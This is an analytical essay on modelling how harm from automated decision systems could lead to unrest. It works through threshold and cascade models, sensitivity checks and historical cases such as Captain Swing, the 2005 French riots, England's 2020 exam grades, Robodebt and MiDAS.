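Before trusting a forecast, a modeller should check how much it changes when the inputs vary within their margins of error. Suppose a study of the four-sector city can measure the spillover c to within 0.05.

| Estimated c | Total if c is 0.05 lower | Total at the estimate | Total if c is 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| 0.15 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 12.5 |
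| 0.25 | 12.5 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 50 | No finite total |

The same margin of error hardly matters when spillovers are weak, but it makes the forecast useless near the limit. Forecasts of growth over time have a similar problem because small errors compound. If bias multiplies by between 1.00 and 1.10 each round, then after 20 rounds it could be anywhere from unchanged to 6.7 times as large.

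Mistaking a shared cause for a spillover causes an even larger error. In the earlier example of lenders and landlords, it made a spillover of 0.05 look like 0.3. The linear model gives a total of 5.9 points if every link is 0.05 and 50 points if every link is 0.3. Errors like this can be larger than the statistical margin, so the sensitivity check should include a run that assumes part of each measured link comes from a shared cause.

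The four-sector city has twelve links, and the errors in their estimates may not cancel out. A better approach is to draw all twelve at random from their plausible ranges, several thousand times, and report how often the eigenvalue exceeds 1. Averaging the totals would be misleading because a few draws near that limit would dominate the average. *FairSense* (2025) applies sensitivity analysis to simulations of automated systems, including a policing model that sends extra officers to the 50 locations with the highest predicted crime.

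Varying a model's parameters won't reveal a missing or misplaced feedback loop. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* criticises existing simulations of long-term bias because researchers build each model for one purpose, which makes it hard to compare the assumptions or see which part of the system drives the feedback. It distinguishes five kinds of feedback loop, which enter at different points in the decision process. Two models can fit the same ten years of data but give different predictions for the eleventh because one places the feedback in the applicants' behaviour and the other in the records.

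Some mistakes show up in the output. Entering c = 0.4 in the formula for the city gives a total of minus 25 points, because the formula has no meaning beyond the limit. A total above 100 percent of residents means the model lacks saturation. If dividing credit into mortgages and credit cards makes a stable city unstable, the modeller has probably counted the same harm twice.

Other mistakes appear only when the model is tested on data that weren't used to build it. A modeller can do this by estimating the rates from the first half of the records and forecasting the second half. If a compounding model overestimates the harm by more each year, the harm is probably levelling off. If a linear model does well for years and then misses a sharp rise, it may lack a threshold, although a recession could also have caused the rise. A fall in recorded harm may only mean that discouraged residents have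 stopped applying.

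## Modelling the step from harmed people to unrest

We could forecast accurately how many residents will lose work, credit or a home and still not know how they will respond. The usual starting point for modelling their response is the threshold model of riots, in which each person joins once the number of others rioting reaches that person's threshold. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join. Then the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

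If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first rioter would still break the window, but nobody would be willing to be the second, so the riot would end with one person. Newspapers would probably report a crowd of radicals in the first square and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both.

### How much depends on one person

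Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the number of rioters first rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reached roughly 12.2. The average threshold stayed at 25, so a survey of people's average anger would not have detected the change.

Chance also affects how many people riot. Suppose every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common in a city, and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37 percent of these crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14 percent contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. Half the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, while others drawn from the same city can produce many. A larger city may also have more riots even if its residents are no angrier. If each incident independently has a 10 percent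 chance of becoming a large riot, a town with one incident has a 10 percent chance of at least one large riot, and a city with ten incidents has a 65 percent chance.

All this would make forecasting almost hopeless if people followed their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people act slightly at random, so that someone sometimes joins a little too early or holds back a little too long. At one of their noise levels, a person with threshold 2 has about a 45 percent chance of joining a single rioter in each round, so the lack of anyone with threshold 1 seldom stops the riot. This randomness made the crowd more predictable, because the outcome depended more on how strongly people wanted to act and less on who happened to be present. It could also start a riot in a crowd with no instigator. These were simulations, so they don't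 show how noisy real crowds are, but they suggest that the extreme sensitivity of Granovetter's model comes partly from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly.

Some threshold models have no tipping point. In *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, Fontanari (2026) calculated how many people eventually join a single instigator. In one version, the share of people whose threshold is at most a fraction x of the population is x^α. If α is 0.9, then 1.6 percent of people would join once 1 percent were active, and in a very large population everyone ends up joining. If α is 1.1, only 0.6 percent would join, and the movement dies out. But if the population also contains many people who would join only when nearly everyone else had, participation rises smoothly from zero as α falls below 1, with no sudden jump. A modeller therefore needs to know something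 about the residents most reluctant to join, as well as those most willing, to tell whether a city has a tipping point.

### What each failure passes on

Granovetter's riot model has the same equations as the bankruptcy model that Lorenz and colleagues describe. This doesn't show that riots behave like financial crises in general, because the match is with only one kind of financial model, which is different from Eisenberg and Noe's clearing rule.

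The models differ in the load, which is the stress a failing node adds to others. In the riot model and the matching bankruptcy model, each failure adds a fixed amount, however badly the node was hit. In a second class, a failing node passes on everything it was carrying, as in the care home, where the remaining carers had to take over all of a sick colleague's hours. In a third class, which includes the clearing rule, the node keeps carrying what it can and passes on only the excess, just as a failed bank still pays its creditors whatever it has left.

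A very large network in which every node affects every other shows how much this matters. The buffers follow a normal distribution with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the stress in the riot model when every node fails. In all three classes, 2.7 percent of the nodes fail at the start.

| What a failing node passes on | Example | Final share of nodes that fail |
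|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount | Riots, one model of bankruptcies | Practically all |
| Its whole load | Carers, power lines | 3.1% if each node starts with a load of 0.25, practically all if it starts with 1 |
| Only the excess | Clearing rule | 2.8% |

Lorenz and colleagues found no sudden jump in the third class when thresholds were normally distributed. The first class had a jump unless thresholds were high and varied widely, and in the second a jump always separated total breakdown from partial survival. A forecaster who applied the clearing rule to protests would therefore rule out sudden outbreaks that the riot model allows. Applying the riot model to unpaid debts would be the opposite mistake, because it would allow sudden jumps that the clearing rule excludes.

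Even within the first class, the outcome depends on how influence is divided. In the riot model, a person with many contacts needs more of them to act before joining, but can influence all of them at full strength. In another version, a failing node shares a fixed amount of stress among its neighbours. Lorenz and colleagues give an example with nine nodes in which the failure of the best-connected node brings down the whole network in the riot model but no other node in the second version. Protest seems closer to the riot model, because a union organiser with 40 contacts doesn't split a fixed amount of influence among them.

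### Thresholds that nobody can see

A supervisor can read a bank's buffer from its accounts, but a person's riot threshold is much harder to observe because it depends on what they stand to gain or lose in a particular situation. When police arrive, most people's risk goes up, but some may find the confrontation more attractive. Granovetter also mentions cautious people who would join once half the crowd had joined and leave once 90 percent had, for fear of reprisals. With enough of them, participation could rise and fall without ever settling. A failed bank, by contrast, doesn't recover when too many others fail.

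People may also hide what they want. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argues that those who dislike their government often pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak. They weigh the rewards of publicly taking a side, which increase with the number of people on it, against the discomfort of pretending. In a simple version, let S be the share of people a resident expects to support the opposition, and x how strongly she privately prefers it, both between 0 and 1. If each side's reward equals its share of support, and honesty counts as much as reward, she joins the opposition when

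S + x > (1 − S) + (1 − x), or S > 1 − x.

Someone with an x of 0.8 joins the opposition only when she expects more than 20 percent of people to be on that side. Until then she looks like a supporter of the government. If a small event makes the opposition seem larger, she and others like her may switch within days, which makes the opposition seem larger still.

Kuran's best example is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. After the revolution, writers easily found conflicts that made it look inevitable. Anyone who tests a model on past unrest risks doing the same. But Kuran chose revolutions that surprised people, so we can't learn from his cases how often discontent stays hidden.

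Residents of a democracy risk less by criticising a benefits office than Iranians did by criticising the Shah, so anonymous surveys should reveal more. The surveys may still miss claimants who are afraid to complain to the office that decides their next payment.

A modeller can try to infer thresholds from earlier behaviour. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier with data on when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from women's characteristics in 18 villages and used them to predict what happened in the other five. The threshold model did far better than ordinary statistical methods when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less. Granovetter warned that some of the characteristics couldn't have been measured beforehand, so a real forecast would have been less accurate.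 Riots would probably be even harder to predict, since they are rarer and people have good reason to hide that they took part.

### Friends, strangers and social media

In the simplest riot model, everyone sees everyone else and is influenced equally by friends and strangers. Granovetter also considered what happens if friends count double. Suppose a man will join once half the crowd has, and 48 of 100 people are rioting. If he knows 20 people in the crowd and 15 of them are rioting, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so he joins.

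Divided loyalties can have the opposite effect. Suppose Granovetter's first crowd splits into people with even thresholds and people with odd thresholds, and each group counts only its own members. In the even group, the person with threshold 0 riots, but the next person won't join until two others are rioting. Nobody in the odd group has threshold 0, so nobody there starts. Only one person riots instead of 100, even though everyone's threshold is the same as before. A model that treats all harmed residents as a single movement will overestimate unrest if those residents blame different institutions or distrust one another.

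Whether unrest spreads also depends on how people are connected. Centola and Macy (2007) argue in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* that a single contact is enough to pass on a disease or a piece of news, but people usually need encouragement from several others before they do something demanding, risky or controversial. They give four reasons: joining becomes more worthwhile as more people take part, several independent sources make a claim more believable, friends' participation makes an action seem legitimate, and strong emotions spread more easily in a gathering.

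A rumour can spread from one neighbourhood to another through a single friendship. In the ring-shaped networks that Centola and Macy analysed, behaviour that people adopt only after *a* of their contacts have adopted it needs *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties between two neighbourhoods to spread, which is three ties if people need two contacts and six if they need three. Replacing some local friendships with random distant ones could speed up the spread if people needed only a few contacts, but replacing too many stopped it. News that a vendor's software is biased could therefore reach the whole city even if a protest against it stayed in one neighbourhood.

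*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) shows that this result can reverse if people occasionally act after only one contact has. The behaviour then spreads slowly through each neighbourhood until enough people are active to recruit others at a distance, and random distant ties make it spread faster. The chance of acting early must exceed roughly n^(−1/a), where n is the number of people and a is the number of active contacts they normally need. For 100,000 residents, that is about 0.3 percent if people need two contacts and 5.6 percent if they need four, though the theory gives only the order of magnitude. The reversal fails if people drop out as soon as they notice that few others have joined.

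Eckles and colleagues are probably right about easy, low-risk actions such as signing a petition, since studies of how behaviour spreads often find people acting after one contact. An illegal strike or a night of rioting may be closer to Centola and Macy's model, in which people need several contacts before they act. Residents harmed by software are also less likely to know one another than workers laid off by a factory on the same day. Screening systems reject people one at a time, often at home, so the people rejected may have only the vendor in common and may never have heard its name.

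### Does harm make people protest?

None of these models explains how a refused loan changes someone's threshold. Granovetter deliberately leaves out the origin of people's preferences, which researchers disagree about.

One tradition treats harm as the main cause. In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), Ted Gurr argued that anger comes from relative deprivation, the gap between what people believe they deserve and what they think they can get. On this view, a rejected job applicant will be much angrier if she learns that less qualified applicants got interviews. The economist Frances Stewart focused instead on horizontal inequalities, her term for those between ethnic, religious or other groups. If the richest members of one group swap incomes with the poorest members of another, inequality among individuals stays the same, but inequality between the groups may change a lot. Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils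 Weidmann and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch found in 2011 that ethnic groups much poorer or much richer than their country's average were more likely to take part in civil wars. This supports the idea that harm concentrated in one group matters more than the same harm scattered at random. But a civil war needs weapons and leaders, so we can't use the finding to estimate how many refused loans would cause a riot.

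Other researchers point out that grievances are common but protest is rare. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued in 1977 that movements depend mainly on resources, such as money, time, organisations and outside supporters. If they are right, harm from automated decisions can make unrest less likely. The warehouse worker needs savings both to get through a month without benefits and to take a day off for a demonstration. With little saved, she is more likely to lose her home and less able to protest about it. A model that treats unrest as just another kind of failure would wrongly predict that savings make it less likely.

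People whom institutions treat harshly can also come to believe that protest is pointless. Joe Soss compared two American welfare programmes in the 1990s. Mothers who received cash aid often felt at the mercy of their caseworkers and concluded that government in general doesn't listen to people like them. People on disability insurance had better experiences and were more willing to take part in politics. Vesla Weaver and Amy Lerman found in 2010 that Americans who had been in contact with the police, courts or prisons voted less and trusted government less, and that the differences were larger for more serious contact. Brayne's finding that such people avoid institutions that keep records fits this pattern, as does the prediction by Darius and colleagues that most people in their welfare scenario would give up.

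These studies mostly compare people who may have differed beforehand, so they probably overstate the institutions' effect. They also measure routine politics much better than unrest, and someone who stops voting can still take part in a riot. The Watts riot of 1965 began after a traffic stop, and Granovetter notes that it involved more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days.

Both sides could be right about different people, and the mix makes a large difference. In a crowd whose thresholds are normally distributed with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12, about 4 percent riot. Now suppose automated decisions harm a tenth of the crowd.

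| Effect of the harm on thresholds | Final share who riot |
|---|---|
| No effect | 4% |
| All those harmed need 10 points fewer rioters before joining | Practically all |
| A fifth of those harmed need 10 points fewer, the rest 10 points more | 4% |

In the last case, the harm is as widespread as in the second and may be just as severe. A modeller who assumed that harm always lowers thresholds would forecast a citywide riot, but nothing would change. A structural cause may also matter only in some places. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita (2017), a small revolutionary group uses violence to convince the public that discontent is widespread. The same society can settle into a state where revolution is possible and social conditions affect how many people take part, or into one where revolution certainly won't happen and those conditions have no effect.

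### Whom people blame

People also have to notice that software harmed them and decide that someone is responsible. In Bigman's experiments, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, people were less outraged by the same unfair outcome when an algorithm caused it than when a person did, because they think of machines as lacking prejudiced motives. They were also less likely to hold the company legally liable. The paper suggests that this could weaken collective action against discrimination.

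*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that when an AI system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, people blamed its developer and user more, but did not blame the system more. A protest movement might therefore do better to target the agency that bought the software than the software itself.

*The Technology of Outrage* (2024) takes the opposite view of automated decisions. It argues that when a loan officer can say only that the computer refused the loan, the applicant has nobody to appeal to, and this loss of power can itself cause political outrage. That seems plausible for someone who has tried to appeal and failed, but the paper only argues that people should be expected to react this way, while the other two works measured reactions to described cases. Reading about an unfair decision, however, is very different from losing income because of one.

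The British exam protests of 2020 show that an algorithm can provoke collective action. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) recounts how a grading algorithm tended to lower the grades that teachers had given state school students and was more likely to raise those of private school students. Days of angry protest followed. Conditions for protest were unusually favourable because the students got their results on the same morning, could compare them with their teachers' grades, and already knew one another. Rejected job applicants usually have none of these advantages.

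### When the authorities respond

Protesters choose whether to act, partly based on how they expect the authorities to respond, whereas banks in a cascade model don't decide whether to fail and nobody bargains with them. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) models an activist's decision to organise as depending on how likely the authorities are to meet the movement's demands compared with how likely they are to repress it. Its measure of repression also counts activists who never organise. The absence of protest in a city may therefore mean that residents are content or that they expect to be punished for protesting.

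*Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (2025), which models the Tunisian uprising, found that revolt takes off once each active person activates at least one other on average. The same threshold applies to failing banks. Longer imprisonment didn't change the threshold, but each doubling of the prison term roughly halved activity after a revolt had started, though never to zero. Better detection of rebels wasn't enough to bring activity very low either.

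Concessions have no good equivalent in the cascade models. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Thomas Schelling applied one threshold model to both bank runs and revolutions. Both start in a similar way, with people watching what others do, but they can end very differently. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and has lent the money for half-built houses, which will be worth 105 if finished and 80 if work stops today. If all the depositors demand their money at once, the bank has to stop the work. The depositors lose 20 and the bank's owners lose their 5, so the run causes the failure that the depositors feared, even though the bank was sound.

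A protest may remove the harm that caused it. The British government dropped the algorithm's exam grades within days, and the Dutch movement against SyRI had a similar aim. Suppose harm from automated decisions grows by 20 percent a year. In any year, protest has a probability p of winning a concession that halves the harm, and a probability r of provoking a crackdown that adds half as much again. On average, the harm multiplies each year by

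1.2 × (1 − 0.5p + 0.5r).

Without protest, harm grows by 20 percent. If p exceeds r by more than one third, harm shrinks. Unrest can therefore be a sign that harm is about to fall, and calm can mean that it will continue. Counting every protest as a failure would make a city look safest when its residents had given up. A riot still injures people and destroys shops, so a model should record both those injuries and damage and any harm the riot helps to end, and keep the two separate.

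### What to add for the city

A model of how harm to residents leads to unrest has to include four things that the bank models leave out: whether people can see what caused the harm, whether they regard it as done to a group they belong to, whether anyone can organise them, and how the authorities respond.

Suppose the benefits office wrongly suspends 2,000 people's payments in a year. One in five learns that software was involved, and half of those, 200 people, think it happened because of where they live or who they are. If one in ten of the 200 knows two others who are ready to act, there are 20 likely protesters. Then a newspaper publishes the story, and four in five of the 2,000 recognise their own case. Half of those, 800 people, again think it happened because of where they live or who they are. A tenants' association brings enough claimants together that half of the 800 know two others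 who are ready to act. There are now 400 likely protesters, twenty times as many as before, from the same 2,000 suspensions.

The modeller can estimate the first three quantities by asking suspended claimants what they think caused the decision, whether the same thing happens to others like them, and whom they would contact about it. Records of earlier appeals, strikes and demonstrations give a rough idea of how often the office concedes. The modeller needs to repeat the survey after any major news report, which may make the old answers useless overnight.

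Some mistakes should be easy to spot. If protests follow publicity while the number of suspensions stays flat, the model has left out visibility. If people with no savings protest less than those who still have some, the model has probably treated low savings as a cause of protest instead of an obstacle to it. And if the office abandons the software after the first demonstration, a model without concessions will keep predicting more unrest each year from a harm that has ended.

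## Checking the model against what has happened

Past events can test the model only if some of them could have counted against it. The evidence would favour the model if places that suffered more harm had more unrest than similar places that suffered less, if the harm came before the unrest, and if a model fitted to earlier years predicted later ones better than a simple average does. It would count against the model if people repeatedly suffered heavy harm in several sectors, knew what had caused it, and did nothing, or if unrest broke out just as often where there was little harm. The modeller has to write these conditions down in advance, because otherwise a lack of unrest can be interpreted as a sign that harm is still building up.

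Researchers have tested parts of the chain from harm to unrest, mostly with harms that had nothing to do with software.

### Much grievance, little unrest

Unrest on a national scale is rare. In *Measuring Social Unrest Using Media Reports*, Barrett, Appendino and colleagues (2020) counted articles about protests, riots and revolutions in major American, British and Canadian news outlets, and treated sharp monthly peaks as possible unrest. They checked the peaks by hand and removed about 100 false alarms, some caused by mentions of Iranian institutions with "Islamic Revolution" in their names. That left 581 events in 130 countries between 1985 and 2020. In a typical month, about 1.3 percent of countries had an event, or about one per country every six or seven years.

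Even during a wave of unrest, most places stay calm. In the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32, the largest wave of unrest in English history, 86 percent of parishes had no riot.

A forecaster who knew nothing about harm could predict calm for every country in every month and be right almost 99 percent of the time, so the share of correct forecasts is a poor measure of success. A better test is whether using information about harm produces better forecasts than using only each country's usual rate of unrest.

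### Budget cuts and threshing machines

Cuts in public spending can harm many people at once, much as mass suspensions by a benefits office would. In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth counted riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. When spending rose as a share of GDP, a country had fewer than 1.4 of these incidents a year on average. Mild cuts made no difference. The average was 2.7 when cuts exceeded 3 percent of GDP and about 4 when they were 5 percent or more. Tax rises had little effect.

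A recession could cause both the cuts and the unrest, so Ponticelli and Voth used the fact that governments tend to follow their neighbours' earlier budget decisions, leaving out neighbours that had unrest. With this method, they estimated that an extra cut of 2.5 percent of GDP led to 1.7 more incidents per 10 million people. A simpler comparison, which related each country's cuts directly to its unrest, gave only 0.16. The average was 0.7, so such a cut raises unrest by about a fifth according to the simpler comparison, but more than triples it according to the first method. The simpler figure may be too low because governments avoid cuts when they expect trouble. But in the strictest version of the test, neighbours' decisions predicted a country's own cuts slightly less well than the first method usually requires, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

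The timing doesn't fit a slow build-up well. Unrest rose in the same year as the cuts, and the previous year's cuts had almost no effect. In Italy, protests against cuts to pensions and social benefits in the 1995 budget were concentrated in October and November 1994, so people were reacting to what they expected to lose. Looking back only one year can't rule out resentment that builds up over decades, but a model in which people protest only after losing something would not have predicted the Italian protests.

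The effect of cuts appeared mainly in full democracies and in countries with more telephones. Ponticelli and Voth consider the telephone finding only suggestive, but both results fit theories in which protest depends on repression and on people's ability to reach one another.

The Captain Swing riots are closer to the case of AI because a new technology helped cause them. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farms needed fewer workers. From August 1830, labourers burned property, attacked officials and broke machines in more than 3,000 incidents. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compared 9,674 parishes, using newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate the machines. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent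 in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with at least one.

Farmers may have bought fewer threshing machines where they feared riots, or more in parishes that were restless for other reasons, so Caprettini and Voth compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred not to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with heavier soil had fewer machines and fewer Swing riots, but about as much unrest as other parishes before 1830. This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots.

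The estimated size of the effect is harder to believe. The soil method gives about 6.5 extra riots for each recorded machine. With about 600 machines in the data, that adds up to about 3,900 extra riots, but only about 3,000 riots took place. The records miss many machines, which inflates the figure per machine but doesn't explain why the total exceeds the number of riots.

Even a real cause can be a poor predictor. Suppose someone in 1830 had forecast riots in every parish with a recorded machine and nowhere else. The forecast would have been right for about 134 of those 513 parishes, and it would have missed about 1,250 of the 1,380 parishes where people rioted. Better records of machines would have helped, but many riots had other causes, such as a poor harvest.

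Other sources of income seem to have acted as a buffer. The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where a labourer could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed much of the common land, on which many labourers had kept a cow or some sheep. These comparisons are less reliable than the main result because the soil method doesn't work well on smaller samples. Still, they support giving residents of the hypothetical city a larger buffer when some employers read applications by hand.

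The labourers had an advantage over rejected job applicants because a whole village lost the same winter work, and everyone could see the machine and knew which farmer owned it.

### How riots spread across France

On 27 October 2005, two young people died in an electricity substation in Clichy-sous-Bois, a poor suburb of Paris, while trying to escape a police patrol. Over the next three weeks, riots spread to more than 800 French municipalities, even though the rioters stayed in their own neighbourhoods. *Epidemiological modeling of the 2005 French riots* (Bonnasse-Gahot, Berestycki and colleagues, 2017) uses 44 days of daily police records to model the riots like an epidemic. In the model, people who might riot join at a rate that depends on how much rioting there is, with nearby riots counting for more than distant ones. Rioters drop out at a constant rate, after about four days on average.

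In a single suburb, the riot grows if each rioter recruits more than one other person before dropping out. Suppose 1,000 people might join, and each rioter drops out after four days. Each day, a rioter recruits 0.04 percent of the people who haven't yet joined. At first, each rioter recruits 0.4 people a day, or 1.6 in four days, so the riot grows. Once 375 people have joined, only 625 are left, so each rioter recruits just one person in four days. The riot then starts to shrink, even if the authorities concede nothing.

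The model reproduced the size and timing of the riots across France with fewer than ten adjustable numbers and one social statistic, the number of men aged 16 to 24 who had left school without a diploma. When Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues removed the effect of distance, the model no longer produced a wave and got the size of the riots wrong. Since everyone in France could follow the riots on television, this suggests that news alone wasn't enough to make people join. The model also fitted much worse when it used the share of residents who were rioting instead of their number. This is some evidence that people's thresholds for joining depend on how many others are rioting rather than on what share of residents are.

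The model explains how the riots spread, but not why they began. Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues fitted it to events that had already happened and took the deaths in Clichy-sous-Bois as the starting point. The same suburbs had been poor for years, so poverty alone does not explain why the riots began when they did. To calculate the chance that such an incident starts a wave of riots, researchers would also need data on similar incidents after which unrest did not spread.

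The model made one prediction that the researchers could check. They had no police data for Fleury-Mérogis, a town south of Paris, but the model indicated noticeable rioting there. They then searched the news and found that someone had burned down a kindergarten in the town on 6 November.

### How well forecasts of unrest work

Barrett and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund found that the monthly rate of unrest roughly triples after an event in the same country and doubles after one in a neighbouring country. The increase mostly disappears within nine months. Yet past unrest was no better as a predictor than a country's average rate, partly because unrest remains very unlikely even when the rate triples. If the usual rate is 1.3 percent a month, tripling it gives about 4 percent.

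In *Forecasting Social Unrest*, Redl and Hlatshwayo (2021) trained a machine-learning model on more than 340 economic, social and political indicators from 125 countries. It correctly forecast the following year's unrest about two thirds of the time, and its most important indicators included high levels of unrest and food price inflation. The importance of earlier unrest seems to contradict the finding by Barrett and colleagues. Both findings can be true if past unrest mainly shows which countries are prone to it, because a country's average rate of unrest shows that too.

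A model that is right two thirds of the time can still give mostly false warnings, because unrest is uncommon. Suppose 18 of the 125 countries will have unrest next year, which is about what a monthly rate of 1.3 percent implies. If the model is right about two thirds of these countries and two thirds of the others, it gives 12 correct warnings and about 36 false ones, so only a quarter of its warnings are correct. A government could still use them to decide where to look more closely, but not to conclude that a riot is coming.

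*Reported Social Unrest Index* (Barrett, 2024) lists causes of unrest from June 2023 to July 2024, and none of them is an automated decision. They include a police shooting in France, judicial reform in Israel, tax changes in Kenya, delayed elections in Senegal and a dispute over police pay in Papua New Guinea. This is weak evidence against the claim about AI, because the index includes only events large enough for the foreign press to cover, which would exclude a protest by claimants outside one city's benefits office.

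### Exam grades, welfare debts and fraud accusations

Three well-documented cases show how people responded when automated decisions went wrong. All three systems followed fairly simple rules, and none was AI in the current sense.

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked schools to predict each student's grade and to rank the students in every subject. For most classes, Ofqual then used a formula instead of the predicted grades. It took the school's results in that subject from the previous three years, adjusted them for the new students' earlier exam results, and assigned the resulting grades in order of rank. If a school usually got one top grade in a subject, the student ranked second was unlikely to get one, however good her work. Very small classes kept their teachers' predictions, which tended to be generous. This helped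 private schools, where small classes are more common.

On 13 August, about 280,000 A-level grades, or 39 percent, came out lower than teachers had predicted. Nobody sat the exams, so nobody knows how many grades were wrong. When Ofqual tested its method on the 2019 exams, the method reproduced the actual grade only about two thirds of the time, even in subjects where it did well. Hundreds of students demonstrated in London, lawyers prepared challenges, and members of the governing party complained. Four days after results day, the government let students use their teachers' grades if these were higher. Scotland had reversed similar results the week before. Some students had already lost university places, and the government lifted its limit on student numbers so that universities could admit more of them.

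The Australian government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income averaged 500 dollars a fortnight, so the system counted 500 dollars of undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefits. Unless she could disprove this with old payslips, the government demanded money from her.

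The scheme began in 2015. In 2016 the government removed most human checks, and the number of letters rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Within months, newspapers were full of complaints and volunteers had set up a website, #NotMyDebt, to collect people's stories, but the government continued the scheme. In November 2019 it conceded in court that a debt calculated by averaging had no legal basis, although its own lawyers had warned of this in 2014. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and had collected about 751 million. Two mothers told a later royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving such demands. The government refunded the money, paid 112 million in compensation under a settlement and agreed in 2025 to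 pay another 475 million.

In October 2013, Michigan introduced MiDAS, a computer system that handled unemployment benefits. It compared claimants' records with those of their employers and treated differences as possible fraud. It sent claimants questions, often through online accounts they no longer used. If someone didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without staff reviewing the case. The state demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

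The state's own review, completed in 2017, found that 85 percent of about 40,000 fully automated fraud findings by MiDAS were wrong. Staff had taken part in another 23,000 findings, and 44 percent of those were wrong, bringing the total to about 44,000 false accusations. Claimants and a trade union sued in April 2015, and the state stopped the fully automated findings later that year. It refunded about 21 million US dollars and agreed in 2022 to settle another lawsuit for 20 million.

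| | England's exam grades | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 280,000 lowered grades | 433,000 people | 44,000 false accusations |
| Error rate | Unknown, because nobody sat the exams | No averaged debt had a legal basis | 85% when fully automated |
| Time until the problem became public | Same day | Months after the expansion in 2016 | About a year and a half |
| Time until the authorities gave way | Four days | More than four years | About two years |
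| Main response | Street protest | Online campaign, press, lawsuits | Lawsuits |
| Remedy | Teachers' grades | Refunds and compensation | Refunds and compensation |

### Total harm or shared experience

The case that did the most harm did not lead to the most protest. Robodebt affected more people than the other two, lasted for years and took money from people who had little, but the students were the ones who took to the streets. Their exam grades did the least lasting damage of the three, because most students got their teachers' grades within a week.

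Shared experience explains this difference better. The students knew one another and all got their results at once, and the farm labourers and French rioters lived close to others with the same grievance. Australian claimants, however, got letters at home over several years, and many first assumed they had made a mistake themselves. Some people in Michigan didn't know the state had accused them until it took their tax refund. The parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal were also isolated from one another.

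Robodebt used the same kind of averaging before and after it expanded, but #NotMyDebt began only once thousands of people were getting letters every week. Both the number of people harmed and the chance of meeting someone else with a letter rose at that point, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Most of the campaign took place online, in the press and in court, which shows that a shared experience isn't enough for mass protest.

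The students differed from the benefit claimants in other ways. Nobody had accused them of fraud, so they could complain without shame. They also had a deadline, since universities were about to give their places away. A remedy was ready because schools had already submitted the teachers' grades, and Scotland's reversal had shown that protest could work. Three main cases are too few to tell how much each difference mattered.

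The amount of harm still matters when people share an experience. A whole country learns about a budget at about the same time, and larger budget cuts in Europe led to more unrest than smaller ones. This supports multiplying the harm by the chance that people recognise it and can find one another, as in the example of the 2,000 suspended payments.

All these cases are known because someone exposed them, and this distorts the comparison. Suppose that each year a tenth of the faulty systems still hidden come to light. After five years, a researcher will know about 41 percent of the systems, which will have taken 2.8 years on average to discover, while the average for all the systems is ten years. The known cases therefore make discovery look faster than it is, and they probably make protest look more common, because protest is one of the ways faults become known.

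None of the three cases tests the whole claim about biased AI. The exam formula disadvantaged strong students at schools with weak past results, which is a kind of group harm, but the government withdrew the grades before much harm could spread to other parts of the students' lives. Robodebt and MiDAS caused debt and hardship over several years, but mainly through errors that could affect anyone on benefits with an irregular income. These two cases come closest to the long build-up of harm that the claim describes, and neither ended in riots.

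### Protest over AI in 2025 and 2026

People have protested about AI itself in the past two years, but for several reasons. A modeller who counts all these protests as responses to biased decisions will greatly overestimate the link between biased AI and unrest.

Some protests over AI have been about jobs or the fear that AI will become too powerful to control, rather than about algorithms that treat groups unfairly. American video game performers went on strike from July 2024 until the summer of 2025, largely to stop companies from using AI copies of their voices and movements without consent and pay. In September 2025, activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London to demand that the companies stop racing to build more capable systems.

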